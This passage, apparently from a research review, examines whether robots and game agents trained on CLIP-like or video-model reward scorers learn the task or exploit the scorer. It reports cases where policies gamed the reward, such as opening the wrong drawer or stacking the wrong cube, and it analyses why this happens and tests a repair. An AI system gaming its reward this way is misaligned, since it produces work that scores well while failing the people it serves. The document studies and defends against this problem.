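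To isolate the effect of false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with simulated scorers that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents below also got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

| Simulated helper reward | Agents that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Correct | 100% |
| Also pays a little for getting near each target | 73.3% |
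| Pays for steps in any order | 16.7% |

In the first row, the scorer never rewards anything, which the researchers treat as the extreme case of missing rewards. By that measure, missing rewards did not lower the success rate, but both types of false positive did. When steps could be rewarded in any order, agents kept pursuing the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it. Completing every step would still have earned the most reward, but the false positives stopped agents from finding that behavior. An inaccurate score similarly kept Fu and colleagues' robot arms from finishing their tasks.

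A second simulation varied the amount of each error. One scorer left out x% of the correct rewards, and the other added small rewards at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives did more damage, but the two percentages measure different things, so the experiment can't show that one false positive is worse than one missing reward. The researchers also showed theoretically that overestimating a state's value removes a bound on how far the agent can fall short, but this doesn't mean that overestimates always do more harm.

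Their fix, BiMI (binary mutual information), pays for each instruction at most once, and only if the similarity passes a threshold set from known correct examples. It also pays less for instructions that seem to succeed too often:

r = max(h − f, 0)

where h is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and f is the share of steps at which it passed in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" passed at 30% of steps, the next success pays 0.7.

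The correction tripled the frame-level score in Minigrid, raised it slightly in Montezuma's Revenge and lowered it in Crafter, where agents have to repeat actions such as drinking. The last row of the table gives a more useful comparison. Adding the corrected CLIP reward to the exploration bonus raised the score a lot in Montezuma's Revenge and by only 2 points in Minigrid, and lowered it by almost 9 points in Crafter.

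### Do more accurate scorers train better robots?

Validation accuracy was a better guide to success in a study of robot arms. *RoboReward* trained language models to rate the final result of an attempt from 1 to 5, based on a video. In three simulated tasks, robots were trained with different versions of such a scorer, and their success had a correlation of 0.83 with the scorer's accuracy on held-out recordings.

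In tests on a real arm, the more accurate reward model also led to higher success rates. Training with human rewards raised success from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey, and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer. With rewards from RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model, the arm reached 50% and 80%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was less accurate on the recordings, it reached only 10% and 45%.

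Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) reported in *Robometer* that RoboReward often gave the maximum score to a robot that picked up the wrong object, an error that average accuracy can hide. The high score ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. In their experiment, success rose from 20% to 55% (11 of 20 trials) with RoboReward's smaller model and to 85% (17 of 20) with their own scorer, Robometer.

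Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame of a video. Liang and colleagues trained it on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures. They also trained it to pick the better of two recordings and to assign no progress when a robot does a different task from the one in the instruction. This training should have prepared it well to reject the wrong object.

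### More success and more wrong drawers

Robometer had the same weakness. *CriticHack* trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's final success probability as the reward. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 millimeters further and failed to open the middle one.

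They started every run from the same policy, which succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They trained five runs on Robometer, five on the true completion of the task, and three on each of two other rewards. They then tested all the final policies on the same 512 starting conditions:

| Training reward | Success (points) | Wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
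| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All four rewards appeared to work when judged by success rate alone. However, task success and wrong-drawer openings both rose in each of the five Robometer runs. In the runs rewarded for true completion, the arm learned the task without learning to open the wrong drawer, so the difference must come from the reward.

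The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training in simulation on Robometer's reward, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. The success rate rose in both cases.

Robometer's published recipe ends an episode when the success probability passes 0.6. In a related experiment on the same task, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of real successes.

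### Why an accurate scorer can still mislead

A common measure of a scorer's accuracy is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer got 0.850 when successes were compared with all failures, but only 0.539 when they were compared with wrong-object failures.

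The overall figure is high because most failures were easy to recognize. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, and for the other 352 Robometer got 0.914. The weighted average is

(72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914) / 424 = 0.850

Luo and colleagues also rescored recordings with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero. When it named the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It detected that the task involved opening a drawer, but not which drawer.

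To predict which outcomes will grow, the researchers use a rule about training that maximizes the score while penalizing distance from the starting behavior. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this objective makes each attempt more or less common according to its score r:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(r/β)

An illustrative case with β = 0.5 shows what follows:

| | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
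|---|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| exp(score/0.5) | 4.95 | 4.48 | 1.49 |
| Share × exp(score/0.5) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Share after training | 34% | 25% | 41% |

The last row divides each product by their sum, 2.50. The share of successes doubles, and the share of the wrong outcome nearly doubles, even though it scores lower than success. To gain share, the wrong outcome only has to score above the average attempt, which here gets 0.38.

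Stronger optimization can first raise the success rate and then lower it. Suppose the wrong outcome scores 0.85 instead, slightly more than success. As β decreases, success rises from 17% to 32% at β = 0.5 and 42% at β = 0.1, then falls to 9% at β = 0.02, where the other 91% is the wrong outcome. A short training run on such a reward would show only the rise, so the absence of a decline within DeepMind's training budget is limited evidence of what longer training would do.

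Luo and colleagues also saw the decline in a more restricted experiment. They froze the robot's controller, which builds each movement from random noise, and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run trained on Robometer's score, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

The researchers also used the rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead to more stacks of the wrong cube when the arm had to stack a red cube on a block. In this task, the starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so a wrong stack usually replaced a correct one. The scores of wrong stacks therefore had to be compared with those of correct stacks rather than with the overall average. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement the researchers had predicted and disappeared in the other two.

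Anyone with a starting policy can run this check before training. It takes 120 to 512 labeled attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But the rule only changes how often existing behaviors occur. A humanoid trained from scratch starts with roughly random movements, which won't include a strange posture it develops later.

### The scorer closest to CLIP

Robometer and RoboReward are large video models, so their errors are weak evidence about CLIP. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is much closer to CLIP, and its score is still the cosine between one picture and one sentence. It starts from CLIP's weights and keeps its architecture, with the same type of image encoder as RN50, which had scored 0% on kneeling. It was further trained on 90,000 video clips of people working in kitchens, partly to match each clip's last frame with its caption, as in CLIP's training, and partly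 to learn how a clip progresses toward that frame.

Luo and colleagues used LIV's score for the final picture as the reward for stacking the red cube, with the frozen controller and the 24 noise sequences. They did four training runs and repeated each with true success as the reward. The table adds up the results of the four runs when the other cube was blue, with 64 attempts per run:

| | Before training | Trained on LIV | Trained on true success |
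|---|---|---|---|
| Correct stacks (of 256) | 81 | 16 | 226 |
| Wrong cube stacked (of 256) | 72 | 177 | 17 |
| Average LIV cosine | −0.170 | −0.163 | −0.177 |

In all four runs, training on LIV raised the score but made the robot worse at the task, while learning the task lowered the score. This is exploitation in the strict sense, because the LIV-trained robot's scenes scored higher than those of a robot that did the task. Neither a failed search nor scores too similar to tell apart can explain this. The simulator also confirmed that the robot had stacked the blue cube.

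The cosines in the last two columns differ by only about 0.014, but the difference was consistent enough to guide training.

In LIV's other runs, the researchers tested the same four policies with a nearly red cube in place of the blue one, and wrong stacks didn't reliably increase in any of them. Perhaps LIV's preference depended on color, and the two cubes were too similar for it to have much effect. Robometer showed the opposite pattern in the same restricted set-up, with wrong stacks increasing in two of five runs with the nearly red cube and in none with the blue one. So an exploit found with one scorer may not work on another.

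None of the six LIV runs on the drawer task reliably increased wrong-object failures. In four of them, the LIV score rose by about 0.022, three times as much as in stacking, but success did not reliably improve and wrong-object failures fell. The extra reward must have come largely from another kind of failure, which the researchers don't describe.

These results are the strongest evidence that a robot can exploit a CLIP-like frame-level reward, but they aren't results for CLIP itself. The negative cosines suggest that the kitchen training changed the scores considerably, since Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine with CLIP.

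### Putting the other objects back

The researchers fixed Robometer's reward without retraining the scorer. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered new pictures for Robometer to score. If the arm had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, the new pictures showed that drawer closed, so the attempt no longer looked like progress.

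On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The rule therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. After training on the repaired reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as after training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, compared with 24.2% under the original reward.

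Two control experiments help explain why it worked. Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back didn't help, so the new rendering alone wasn't responsible. Training with no reward whenever another object moved cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer by more than a millimeter.

The repair has a narrow use because it needs a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction, and a programmer with both could often write a true reward. It also can't correct a wrong posture, since there is no other object to put back. The researchers tested it only with Robometer, so whether it would fix the LIV reward is unknown.

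### What a sound report must show

A study of a CLIP reward should plot scorer reward and ground-truth success throughout training on the same tasks. A final CLIP score isn't enough to establish success, because methods that train on CLIP may score well without satisfying human raters. The reward curve isn't enough either, as with the FetchReach arm, which had a 7% success rate. The study should also include agents trained on a true reward where one exists. Without them, readers can't tell whether a failure comes from the scorer, the learning algorithm or the robot's body.

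Comparing rewards requires several training runs per reward, with each run's result reported. In an early test on a real arm, Luo and colleagues compared one policy per reward over 40 trials. Wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after training on Robometer, but the difference could have been chance. Only the later test, with three training runs per reward and 120 trials, was conclusive.

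Researchers should decide which policy checkpoint to test before they see the results. Luo and colleagues always tested the policy from the last of 40 rounds. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest scorer reward, as Rocamonde and colleagues did, can expose an exploit but can also miss a checkpoint that does the task. Choosing by true success can hide an exploit by selecting a good checkpoint from before it took over. Researchers who choose by score should also report results for the final checkpoint.

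Finally, a report needs to label what agents did when they failed, and sometimes what they did when they succeeded. Robometer training raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer by 15.7 points, but the share labeled as wrong-object failures rose by only 10.9 points, because some attempts opened both drawers and counted as successes. The labels must also be specific enough to identify unexpected exploits. In the LIV drawer runs, the behavior that earned the extra reward was labeled "other failure", so readers can't tell from the published counts what the robot had learned to do.
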